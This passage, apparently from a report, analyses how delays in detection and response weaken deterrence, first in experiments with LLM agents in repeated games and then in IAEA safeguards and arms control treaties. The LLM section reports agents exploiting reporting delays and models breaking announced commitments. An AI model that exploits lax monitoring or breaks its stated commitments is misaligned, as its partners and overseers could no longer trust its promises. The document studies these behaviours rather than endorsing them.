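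The incentive to defect grew with the delay. Against an agent that plays Grim, a defector gains 2 per second until the retaliation takes effect and loses 2 per second afterwards, so defecting yields a net gain if the time left in the game is less than twice the delay. That covers the last 10 seconds of the game when the delay is 5 seconds, and the last 40 when it is 20.

Nishimoto and colleagues attribute the recovery to how often the agents retaliated. Their agents mostly played something close to tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, and often returned to cooperation soon after defecting. At moderate delays, defections led to chains of exploitation and counter-exploitation. At long delays, retaliation arrived so late that fewer of these chains formed.

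To check this explanation, they built a simple model of an agent that plays tit-for-tat with a probability of 80% or 90% and otherwise defects with a probability proportional to the delay. With suitable settings, the model reproduced the U-shape. Their explanation can therefore produce this pattern, but other mechanisms could too.

The experiment's design suggests one such mechanism. Each agent saw only the changes of the previous 15 seconds. With a delay of 20 seconds, retaliation arrived after the record of the original defection had disappeared, so an agent might not have known what had provoked it. A 60-second game also leaves time for at most three such delays, so the game may have ended before some chains of retaliation could continue. The recovery at long delays is therefore weak evidence that slow reporting could help agents cooperate in a lasting relationship. The fall in cooperation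 at moderate delays agrees with both the lag condition and Friedman and Oprea's results with people.

Both models are now outdated, and Nishimoto and colleagues tested only one set of payoffs. Newer models might be better at detecting opportunities to exploit a delay, or they might be less likely to take them.

### Do language models respond to the future and the past?

Many language models seem to cooperate for reasons other than the threat of losing future cooperation. In *CoopEval*, changing the chance of another round had little effect on how much models cooperated in repeated games. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) describes earlier studies with the same result and contrasts the models with people, whose cooperation depends strongly on this chance.

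*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared models with people over 100 rounds. People cooperated more when they kept the same partner than when partners changed. The models generally cooperated more than people did, but they cooperated slightly less with a fixed partner than with changing ones. The pricing agents responded to instructions about patience, so models may take the future into account more when they are prompted to maximise long-run profit. If an agent cooperates whatever its prospects, a high cooperation rate in a test is weak evidence of whether the threat of detection would deter it once it had a strong reason to cheat.

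More information about the past does not necessarily help either. *The Memory Curse* (2026) let agents see between 0 and 80 rounds of past play in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, and told them that another round was very likely. Across seven models, agents tended to cooperate less when they saw longer histories. If an agent becomes less cooperative as its record of past disputes grows, it may lose the benefit of judging many noisy reports together. Designers may therefore do better to give it the outcome of a review than the full history.

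The agents' own behaviour adds another source of noise. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) measured how often models departed from the simple strategy that best described their play. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did so in about 11% of rounds, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano in about 21%. If departures were independent, about a third of ten-round games would contain none at the lower rate, and about 9% at the higher rate. Some departures are systematic, such as defection near a known final round. Still, a partner playing Grim against such an agent would often end cooperation over a single unusual move, even if it observed every choice perfectly.

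Announcements may not resolve this uncertainty as well as they did for Evdokimov and Rahman's students. *When Agents Lie* (2026) measured how often models broke their announced commitments in repeated games. In a public goods game, in which players choose how much to contribute to a shared pool, the GPT model broke 97% of its commitments in the first round but only 5% in the tenth. The Llama model broke about 88% on average in that game, but about 10% in a game about using a common resource. A partner would need to know both the model and the situation before relying on its announcements.

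### How far wording alone moves the results

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, measured how much cooperation depends on seemingly minor choices by the researcher. Their agents played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, with 30 runs for each condition. They told every agent that it was strategic and wanted to maximise its payoff, but wrote this description as plain prose, a bulleted list or a table.

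When two agents running on GPT-5.2 played each other, those with the bulleted description cooperated 76 percentage points less often than those with plain prose. Changing the format shifted cooperation by a similar amount in Claude Haiku 4.5, by about 36 points in Gemini 2.5 Flash and by about 1 point in DeepSeek V3.2. Moral language in the instructions raised cooperation. Reformatting the history of play usually changed cooperation by less than 10 points.

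In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) ran the same games with prompts in English and Vietnamese. The choice of language sometimes affected the models' strategies as much as the choice of model did, though the models tested are now old.

Choosing the prompt and model that best match people's average behaviour can mislead a researcher, because the individual agents may still behave differently from people. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compared nine open-weight models with people who had played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a large network. The best-matching model reproduced the early fall and later levelling off of cooperation, but its agents differed from one another much less than people did and responded differently to their neighbours'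 earlier choices. These responses matter more than the average in a test of monitoring, because they determine what a violator can expect after a report.

The 76-point shift from formatting is very large compared with the 10-point drop that delay caused among Evdokimov and Rahman's participants. Nishimoto and colleagues used the same personality settings at every delay, so a change of persona does not explain their U-shaped curve. But a different format might have made their agents cooperate almost always or almost never, leaving little for delay to change. A convincing test would repeat each delay with several wordings and several families of models. Until someone runs one, the finding that agents can exploit a delay without being told to is more secure than any estimate of how much a given delay reduces cooperation.

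## Violations that pay off before they are found: nuclear safeguards

In the models and experiments described so far, a cheater stops gaining once the other side responds. A state that secretly builds a nuclear weapon, however, still has the weapon when others find out, and they may then hesitate to confront it. The threat of lost cooperation deters such a violation only if the other states can act before it succeeds. Nuclear inspectors have therefore had to decide how quickly they must detect a violation and with what probability.

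### When patience no longer deters

Breakout time is the time a violator needs to turn a violation into an advantage that later punishment cannot undo. Once it has this advantage, the violator earns a payoff of W in every later period, whatever the others do. If the others respond before then, it earns 0 in every later period, as under a trigger strategy.

When the others always respond too late and W is greater than π, a violator benefits at any discount factor if it gives up nothing during breakout. If it does give something up, patience can make the violation more attractive. For example, a government that earns 2 a year from compliance could instead accept 1 a year for three years while it builds a weapon, and earn 10 a year afterwards. It would sacrifice 1 in each of three years to gain 8 in every later year, which is worthwhile if 9δ³ > 1, or δ > 0.48, so only a sufficiently patient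 government would build the weapon.

To deter the patient government, the others must be likely to stop it in time. Let d be the probability that they detect the violation and respond before breakout is complete. A very patient player gives almost no weight to the breakout period itself, so it values the violation at (1 − d)W per period. It complies if this is no more than π, which means

d ≥ 1 − π/W.

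With π = 2 and a prize of W = 10, the probability of timely detection must be at least 0.8. This minimum falls to 0.5 for a prize of 4 and rises to 0.98 for a prize of 100.

The required probability also depends on what happens to a violator that fails. If sanctions or an attack left it worse off than mutual defection by P per period, the condition would become d ≥ (W − π)/(W + P). With P = 10, a probability of 0.4 would be enough. If the others soon forgave the violator and it ended up with 1 per period, the required probability would be 0.89. Forgiveness is therefore more harmful here than in Friedman and Oprea's experiment, because a second attempt might succeed.

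### The time available to inspectors

Detection is timely only if the verification lag plus the response lag is shorter than the breakout time. If breakout takes twelve months and the others need three months to respond, inspectors have nine months to find the violation. A thorough inspection every nine months would always find it in time.

Inspections at random times do worse here. At the same average frequency, they would find the violation within nine months only 63% of the time. Raising this to 80% would take about 2.1 inspections a year, compared with 1.3 on a fixed schedule. Random detection did better in reversible games because very early discoveries counted for more than late ones. Here, all discoveries within nine months are worth the same, and later ones are worth nothing.

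A slow response can leave no time for detection. With a breakout time of four months and the same three-month response lag, inspectors would have one month to detect a violation, and they would need about 19 random inspections a year to find 80% of violations in time. With a breakout time of three months, no frequency of inspection would be enough. The parties would have to respond faster or lengthen the breakout time.

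### One visit and two chances to cheat

Inspectors often cannot visit as frequently as the breakout time requires. Melvin Dresher analysed this problem for the Rand Corporation in 1962. In his model, an inspector has a limited number of visits to spread over a known number of periods, and a violator chooses when to cheat. Game theorists call such models inspection games.

The smallest interesting case has two half-years and one inspection visit. A violation succeeds unless the inspector visits in the same half-year. The state's payoff is 10 if a violation succeeds, 0 if the inspector catches it and 2 if the state complies throughout. The state can see whether the inspector has already visited.

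Let p be the probability that the inspector comes in the first half-year. If the state cheats at once, its expected payoff is 10(1 − p). If it waits, it finds out whether the inspector has used the visit. The visit is over with probability p, and the state can then cheat safely for 10. Otherwise it knows the inspector is still to come, so it complies and earns 2. Waiting is therefore worth 2 + 8p. The inspector's best choice is p = 4/9, which makes the two options equal. The state then expects about 5.6, far more than the 2 it would earn by complying.

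One visible visit cannot deter this state, or any other whose prize W exceeds π. If the inspector might come early, the state might get a safe second half-year, and if the inspector never comes early, the first half-year is safe. If the state couldn't tell whether the visit had taken place, an even chance of a visit in each half-year would deter it for prizes of up to 4. An inspector who visited each half-year with an independent probability of 0.8 would deter the state even with a prize of 10, but would make 1.6 visits a year on average.

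*Inspection Games* (2002), a survey by Rudolf Avenhaus, Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir, stresses the value of commitment. If an inspector were sure that a state would comply, it would skip the visit to save the cost, and the state could then cheat. When neither side can commit itself, the usual result is that the inspector sometimes stays away and the state sometimes cheats. An inspector that can commit in advance to a high enough probability of visiting can secure full compliance. It can make this commitment by publishing an inspection rule backed by a guaranteed budget.

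### How much material, and how soon

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear programmes. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. The standard agreement aims at the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", but does not define these terms. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) reports that an advisory group of technical experts proposed figures for them in 1977, which the agency accepted as provisional guidelines for planning inspections.

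The agency gives its current definitions in a glossary, IAEA (2022):

- A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material from which one cannot rule out the manufacture of a nuclear explosive. It allows for losses during processing.
- Conversion time is the time needed to turn the material into finished metal components for a weapon.
- Detection time is an estimate of the time available to detect a step on the way to a weapon.

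An earlier edition, which Cochran quotes, defined detection time as the longest acceptable delay between diversion and discovery, which in most states should roughly match the conversion time. It also set timeliness goals, which determine how often inspectors check that a large amount of material has not suddenly disappeared. These goals could be longer for states where the agency had found no sign of undeclared material or activities.

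| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in unirradiated compounds, mixtures or scrap | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

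Uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium. The agency counts uranium as highly enriched when at least 20% of it is uranium-235. The significant quantity for natural uranium is ten tonnes.

Timeliness goals set the frequency of inspections, and target detection probabilities determine how much inspectors check on each visit. The IAEA commonly uses three levels: 0.2 (low), 0.5 (medium) and 0.9 (high). To choose a sample from N similar items, it uses the formula

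n = N(1 − β^(1/D)),

where β is the accepted chance of missing the diversion and D is the number of items a state would have to take to obtain a significant quantity. Consider a store of 100 cans, each with 2 kg of plutonium. A state would need to empty four of them, so inspectors have to check 6 cans to reach the low level, 16 for the medium level and 44 for the high one. If each can held 8 kg, the state would need only one, and the high level would require 90 checks. The formula assumes that an inspector who checks an empty can always notices.

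The condition d ≥ 1 − π/W implies that a detection probability of 0.5 deters a patient state only if the prize is at most twice as valuable as cooperation. At 0.9, the prize can be up to ten times as valuable. But a state may have to get past several checks. Three independent checks, each with a detection probability of 0.5, would catch it 87.5% of the time if all three came early enough.

Standard agreements allow at most one routine inspection a year at facilities with very little nuclear material. At other facilities, the frequency depends on the timeliness goals. Inspectors normally give at least 24 hours' notice where there is plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere, but they can make some visits unannounced.

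At plants that make reactor fuel, the IAEA inspects at short notice and on randomly chosen dates. The operator files data on its operations almost in real time, in what the agency calls mailbox declarations. Because the operator files before it knows whether anyone will check, it cannot adjust its records once the inspectors are on their way. In the two-period game, the state profited from knowing when the inspector had finished, but it cannot know this when new inspection dates are chosen at random each time.

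### Goals that may be too slow

Cochran noted that the one-month detection goal for unirradiated plutonium and highly enriched uranium is longer than the time needed to convert them into weapon components. A state with everything else ready could convert the metal in 7–10 days, and inspectors might not check for a month. Cochran found the conversion estimate realistic. In 1945, Los Alamos must have made the last uranium components of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less.

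More frequent inspections would not solve the problem, because even a month is too short for diplomacy. Cochran doubted that the agency's staff could report to its Board of Governors, and the Board to the UN Security Council, before the state had finished the weapon. In terms of the design rule, the response lag alone would then exceed the breakout time. He added that limited resources and resistance from member states kept the frequency of inspections below the goals.

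Measurement error is a separate problem at plants that extract plutonium from spent fuel. The material is handled as liquids and powders, so inspectors compare what went in with what came out and what remains. Cochran estimated the typical discrepancy at 0.5–1% of plutonium throughput. For a small plant that processes 80 tonnes of fuel a year, that is 4–8 kg of plutonium a year, or up to one significant quantity, and some commercial plants are ten times larger.

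The agency generally allows a false alarm in about 1% of its statistical tests. At that rate, if the measurement error has a standard deviation of 8 kg, a test will detect the loss of 8 kg only about 9% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the standard deviation would have to be at most about 2.5 kg. The parties have to decide before breakout is complete, so they can't wait and judge a longer record, as they could with noisy reports in a reversible game.

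The agency's definitions contain a partial answer to Cochran. The conversion times assume that the state has already built and tested all its facilities and made the non-nuclear parts of the weapon, and they leave out transport and final assembly. Most states would need longer. However, a state that intended to break out would make these preparations first, so the short estimates are right for the case that matters most.

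*The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards* (Jennekens and Lovett, 1989) reported that many member states were putting more emphasis on assurance that nobody had diverted material, and less on deterrence through early detection. Opinions also differed on whether to spend effort on finding diversions sooner or on finding smaller ones. An accurate annual account may be enough for a government that mainly wants reassurance about its neighbours, but it does little to deter a state that could finish a weapon in a few weeks.

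The treaty also lets states shorten their breakout time. *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation* (Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues, 2019) quotes an early American interpretation that a state may enrich uranium and stockpile weapon-usable material for peaceful purposes as long as it accepts safeguards. A state can therefore come within weeks of a weapon without breaking the treaty. If inspectors and diplomats cannot act within weeks, the only remedy is a further agreement to limit the stockpile or the equipment.

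### Iraq and undeclared sites

Timeliness goals apply only to material that inspectors know about. Iraq had accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material in 1972, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its main research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, where they found the declared material in place. Meanwhile, Iraq was trying to enrich uranium in undeclared buildings, some of them at Tuwaitha itself. After invading Kuwait in 1990, it also began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel, but the Gulf War interrupted it. Inspectors uncovered the full programme only after the war, when the Security Council had given them much wider powers.

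A violator chooses the route on which it is least likely to be caught. If inspectors would detect a diversion from a declared store with probability 0.9 but a secret enrichment plant with probability 0.1, a state that can build such a plant faces d = 0.1. With π = 2, this risk deters the state only if the prize is at most about 2.2. More visits to the declared store would not change its decision.

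The agency responded in 1993 with a programme to check whether states' declarations were complete as well as correct. The programme led to the 1997 Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement to the standard agreement. States that adopt it provide more information and let inspectors visit more locations, usually at 24 hours' notice. Inspectors already at a nuclear site can ask to see other buildings there at two hours' notice. By June 2025, 144 states had a protocol in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

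### Inspecting the state as a whole

When the agency drew up its inspection rules between 1988 and 1995, it based them on the type of facility and the material in it, and assumed that any state might be able to turn diverted material into a weapon. Under its current State-level approach, the agency instead looks for every technically plausible way a particular state could obtain a significant quantity of nuclear material, including through secret facilities, and estimates how long each would take.

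Experts from member states helped define a model secret facility with standard processing times so that these estimates would be consistent. The IAEA sorts the resulting paths into near term (two years or less), medium term (two to five years) and long term (five years or more). It sets higher detection targets and devotes more inspection effort to short paths and those that involve sensitive material, such as separated plutonium. Analysts also search trade data, publications and other information for signs of secret steps, which routine visits to declared sites would miss.

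This brings inspection closer to the design rule, since the effort now depends on an estimate of each state's breakout time. But the categories are so broad that a state that needs three weeks and one that needs 20 months both have near-term paths, although diplomats could respond in time only to the second. The estimate also depends on how well analysts know what a state can do. If they had underestimated Iraq's engineers in the 1980s, they would have given its secret programme a long path and a low target.

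By mid-2025 the agency had applied its latest version of the method to 45 states. Almost all of them could expect the same number of field visits as before or fewer. All 45 had an Additional Protocol, and the agency had already concluded that all their nuclear material remained in peaceful use. It was still adapting the method for states it knows less about.

### Iran: buying time by agreement

The 2015 agreement between Iran and six powers was meant to make the breakout time long enough for a response. Before the agreement, American officials estimated that Iran could produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb in two to three months. The negotiators aimed to raise this to at least a year and keep it there for at least ten years. Iran agreed to cut its stock of enriched uranium to 300 kg, enrich to no more than 3.67%, and use only about 5,000 centrifuges of an old type for enrichment.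 The IAEA could visit the enrichment plants daily.

The agreement also put time limits on disputes. If the agency asked to visit an undeclared site, Iran and the agency had 14 days to settle the matter. A commission of the parties then had 7 days to decide, and Iran had 3 days to comply. Critics feared that Iran could use these 24 days to remove evidence. That was a real concern for work without nuclear material, but enrichment is harder to hide. Marvin Miller, whom Cochran quotes, explains that enrichment plants can hardly avoid releasing uranium particles and that laboratories can analyse these very precisely.

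If a party complained of a serious breach, up to about 35 days of talks could follow. After that, it could notify the Security Council, and UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so none could protect Iran by blocking action. The process from a disputed visit to renewed sanctions would take about three months, so with a breakout time of a year, inspectors had about nine months to find a violation. The real margin was smaller, because sanctions do not physically stop enrichment and take time to hurt an economy.

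The agreement broke down without a secret breakout. In May 2018, the United States withdrew and restored its sanctions while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year and then began to exceed them openly, presenting each step as a response to the withdrawal. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, and inspectors lost access to its centrifuge workshops. In July 2024, the American secretary of state said Iran could produce enough material for a weapon in one or two weeks.

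IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that by 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* notes that this would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. France, Germany and the United Kingdom did not finish restoring UN sanctions until September 2025, shortly before their right to do so expired. The 2015 nuclear deal had allowed about two months for this process, but it was completed more than six years after Iran first exceeded the deal's limits. Automatic sanctions shorten the delay only if someone is willing to start the process, and governments held back partly because they still hoped to save the deal.

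### Iran: after the inspectors left

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement because it had not cooperated over suspected undeclared material and activities. On the same day, Iran told the agency of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning. The United States joined on 22 June. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, and the agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety.

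The attacks were a much faster response than sanctions, and they probably lengthened the time Iran would need to enrich more uranium. They also ended most of the monitoring. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In September, Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on a procedure for resuming inspections, but Iran declared the agreement void on 20 November, the day the Board passed a new resolution asking for details of Iran's uranium. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and the agency stopped its remaining verification work.

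The Board's own response was slow. The IAEA's statute requires it to report any non-compliance it finds to the Security Council, as Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea (2020) explain in *The IAEA’s Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty’s Verification Mechanism*. The UK Government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, lists five meetings at which the Board put off the report to give Iran more time. The Board reported Iran on 9 September 2026, almost 15 months after finding it non-compliant. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) gives the vote as 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions. By then Iran had suffered two rounds of attacks and the return of UN sanctions, so the referral could add little deterrence.

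Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reports that Iran's ambassador to the agency argued that blaming Iran for the disruption of monitoring confuses cause and effect. This argument is somewhat persuasive about why access ended in June 2025, but it does not explain the Board's original finding, which came a day before the first attack and concerned disputes that had lasted more than six years. Iran has also refused access to sites that the attacks did not damage. The IAEA lists 13 declared facilities that were unaffected by the June 2025 strikes, but its June 2026 report describes recent inspections only at the Bushehr nuclear power station.

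Iran and the United States each now present their conduct as a justified reply to the other's breach. In the theory of repeated games, players avoid such disputes by agreeing in advance on what counts as a breach and what punishment follows. The 2015 agreement set such terms for Iran's obligations, but it gave Iran no comparable way to punish an American withdrawal. Iran could respond only by exceeding the limits and restricting inspections, which shortened the breakout time and made a violation harder to detect.

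In November 2026, inspectors still had no access to Iran's bombed nuclear sites. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Bushehr was the only place they had inspected in the previous quarter. The agency did not know the exact location of the new Isfahan plant or whether it contained nuclear material. The older timeliness goal for highly enriched uranium in chemical compounds was one month, but the agency had been unable to check Iran's stock for 17 months. Satellite images had shown regular traffic near the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored much of this uranium, but they could not show what the vehicles carried.

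Even if inspectors return, they may be unable to establish what happened while they were away. If Iran showed them 400 kg of the uranium enriched to 60%, the missing 41 kg would contain almost one significant quantity. That uranium might be under the rubble of a bombed building or in a secret workshop, and the inspectors could not tell which until someone had cleared the rubble.

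## Arms control treaties and the delay between finding and response

Long delays, like the IAEA Board's in reporting Iran, are common in arms control. Before a government acts on a report of a violation, its analysts must rule out innocent explanations and its leaders must decide whether a response would leave them better off. The table shows what four treaties have let their parties see and do.

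| Treaty | What the parties could observe | How often or how soon | Next step after a suspected breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1988–2019 | Listed bases and one missile factory on each side, until 2001; then only satellites and other intelligence | At first up to 20 short-notice inspections a year, and a constant watch on the factory | Call a meeting of a joint commission, or withdraw on six months' notice |
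| New START, 2011–2026 | Numbers and locations of strategic weapons, and the warheads on selected missiles | Data every six months, notices of changes generally within five days, 18 inspections a year | Raise the matter in a joint commission, or withdraw on three months' notice |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, since 1997 | Declared chemical sites, and any other site on request | Inspectors enter a challenged site within about five days | Request a challenge inspection, or ask the members to suspend the violator's rights |
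| Biological Weapons Convention, since 1975 | Yearly declarations that the treaty itself does not require | No inspections | Consult, or complain to the UN Security Council |

### New START: detailed records, then silence

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on at most 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Twice a year, each side declared how many warheads it had deployed, in total and at each base. It had 30 days to send the figures, so a change made just after one count might not appear in a declaration for seven months. Each side also sent notices of individual changes, which removed much of this delay.

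The US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) describes how inspectors checked the declarations. In each of up to ten inspections a year, the host stated how many warheads each missile at the base carried, and the inspectors then picked one missile and counted its warheads. Suppose a side had 500 missiles and inspectors were equally likely to pick any of them. If it had hidden extra warheads on 50 missiles, ten inspections would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one of those missiles. If it had hidden them on only five, the chance would be about 10%.

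For nine years, the United States and Russia used nearly their full quota of inspections under New START. They had made 328 by March 2020, when they agreed to pause inspections because of the pandemic. Inspections never resumed. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023) describes what followed. In August 2022, the United States announced an inspection and Russia exempted all its facilities, arguing that travel restrictions kept its own inspectors out of the United States. In November, Russia called off a meeting of the treaty's joint commission four days before it was due to start. The United States formally found Russia non-compliant in January 2023, five months after the August refusal, even though Russia had refused openly and no detection was needed. The next month, Russia suspended its participation and stopped sending data, but promised to keep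 to the treaty's numerical limits.

Russia's last declaration, for September 2022, listed 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. At that level, the return of a single loaded submarine from maintenance could have put Russia over the limit. The US State Department concluded with high confidence that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale in 2024, but thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. The department could not certify compliance, but it did not find that the non-compliance threatened American security. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that this assessment relied on "national technical means", the treaty term for satellites and other sensors that a state operates without the other side's help.

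The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to observe its limits for another year without verification, and President Trump had called this a good idea but apparently never answered formally. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia’s Nuclear Weapons*, Russian officials then said that they would respect the limits as long as the United States did. This is a trigger strategy without agreed reports, so each government has to decide from its own intelligence whether the other has exceeded the limits, and satellites cannot easily count the warheads inside a missile.

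### The INF Treaty: eleven years from test to withdrawal

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, and the two sides destroyed 2,692 of them. Its inspections ended in May 2001, as the treaty provided. Seven years later, Russia began testing a new cruise missile. The dates below come from the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, which draws partly on press reports.

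| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2008 | First suspect tests |
| Late 2011 | The Obama administration tells Congress of its concerns |
| May 2013 | It raises them with Russia |
| July 2014 | It publicly accuses Russia of a violation |
| December 2016 | Russia deploys the missile |
| February 2019 | The United States gives notice of withdrawal |
| August 2019 | The treaty ends |

American analysts spent most of the first years working out what the tests meant. The treaty banned ground-launched missiles but allowed sea-launched ones of the same range, which a state could test on land from a fixed launcher. Russia tested the missile from a fixed launcher to a range well over 500 km, which was legal for a sea-launched missile. It also tested the missile from a mobile launcher to a range under 500 km, which was legal for a short-range missile. The analysts had evidence of a banned missile only after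 they established that both series of tests involved the same one.

Some senators suspected a political motive for the delay, because the Senate was debating New START in 2010 and news of a violation might have blocked its approval. The Congressional Research Service says analysts probably just needed data from more than a few launches.

If we date the finding to late 2011, the verification lag was about three years and the response lag almost eight. Russia denied the violation. The United States at first kept most of its evidence secret and did not publish the missile's Russian name, 9M729, until late 2017. Russia then admitted that the missile existed but said that it flew less than 480 km. In January 2019, Russia displayed the missile's canister, but American officials stayed away because a canister on the ground could not show how far the missile flew. Russia also made its own accusations,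 including that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles.

The condition rL ≤ ln(1 + π/g) shows roughly how much the slow response weakened deterrence. If a state discounts the future at 10% a year, a response after three years deters violations that gain it up to 2.9 times the yearly value of cooperation, while a response after eleven years deters only those that gain it at most half that value. This somewhat exaggerates the loss, because Russia can have gained little military benefit from the missile before deploying it in 2016. But the American withdrawal did not remove the missiles, and it freed Russia to deploy more of them openly.

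### Inspection on request, and no inspection at all

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a much faster procedure for suspected violations. Any member can request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, declared or not. The host has no right to refuse. It gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country, and must let them into the site within another 108 hours. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) runs the inspections, and only a three-quarters majority of its Executive Council, voting within 12 hours, can stop one.

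In the convention's first 25 years, no member requested a challenge inspection. One likely reason is that a failed inspection would hurt the accuser. Suppose a government is 80% sure that a site is illegal, and expects inspectors to find proof at an illegal site half the time, since the host has days to clean up. If they found nothing, the government should still be 67% sure, but many other states would consider the accused cleared. The request might also reveal an intelligence source, and the accused could answer with a challenge of its own.

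The response to a violation in Syria did not keep to this timetable. In March 2017, aircraft dropped sarin, a nerve agent, near the Syrian town of Ltamenah. About 15 months later, in June 2018, an OPCW fact-finding mission reported that sarin had very likely been used, but it had no authority to name those responsible. A new team with that authority attributed the attack to the Syrian air force in April 2020. OPCW members suspended some of Syria's rights in April 2021, almost three years after the fact-finding mission's report.

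The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. In 1979, anthrax killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The United States voiced its suspicions the following year, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and nobody had the right to inspect the site. In 1992, Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged that the military had caused the outbreak. The anthrax had come from a weapons programme far larger than Western governments had suspected.

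A member that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. Russia first used this procedure in 2022, when it accused the United States and Ukraine of running illegal laboratories. Only Russia and China voted for its proposed investigation, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and the other ten members abstained. Few believed the accusation, but the procedure would have worked no better for a well-founded one.

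Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would not catch violators and would put defence and business secrets at risk. Both objections have some force in biology, where a vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory can use the same equipment. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe the general dilemma of states that want to limit the military uses of a technology without giving up its civilian ones.

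### When monitoring reveals too much

The American objection to the protocol is an example of a wider problem. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating (the transparency requirement), but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement (the security requirement). Sometimes no level of monitoring satisfies both.

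As a numerical example of their model, suppose two rivals divide a benefit of 1 a year and have a discount factor δ of 0.9, so a lasting agreement is worth 10 to them together. Without one, they fall into an arms race worth 5 to the state that would inspect and 3 to the other. The other state could run a secret weapons programme that costs 0.18 a year and has a 30% chance of succeeding each year. Success would raise that state's value to 8.

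Since the inspecting state can get 5 from an arms race, the agreement can offer the other state at most 5. Let m be the probability that monitoring detects a year of secret work that has not yet succeeded. The state complies if

0.9 × 5 ≥ −0.18 + 0.9 × [0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × (3m + 5(1 − m))],

which requires m ≥ 0.5. If satellites and spies can achieve this, the two states need no inspections.

Suppose instead that satellites and spies achieve only 0.1. The state then has to admit inspectors, and every further 0.1 of detection reveals secrets that shift 0.1 of the arms-race payoff to its rival. The inspecting state therefore demands more for keeping the agreement, which leaves less to reward compliance, so m has to reach about 0.61. The inspected state will tolerate inspections only up to m = 0.8, because beyond that it does better to expel the inspectors and arm openly. An agreement is possible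 if m is between about 0.61 and 0.8. If every further 0.1 of detection shifts 0.2 of the payoff instead, deterrence requires m = 0.8 but the inspected state accepts no more than 0.45, so no agreement is possible.

The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s fit this argument well. Battleships took years to build and were hard to hide from spies and newspapers, so the great powers limited large warships without any inspections. Armies and air forces were harder to watch, because conscripts and civilian aircraft factories could quickly be turned to military use. Britain opposed inspecting them, partly because inspectors would have found its stocks of war material so low that France would have stopped trusting Britain's promise of protection.

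The same trade-off contributed to a war in Iraq. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors, and American officials concluded that it was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. The inspectors wanted access to his palaces and to the office in charge of his personal security while the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had nearly as much reason to refuse access if it had no weapons as if it did, so a refusal was weak evidence of hidden weapons, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

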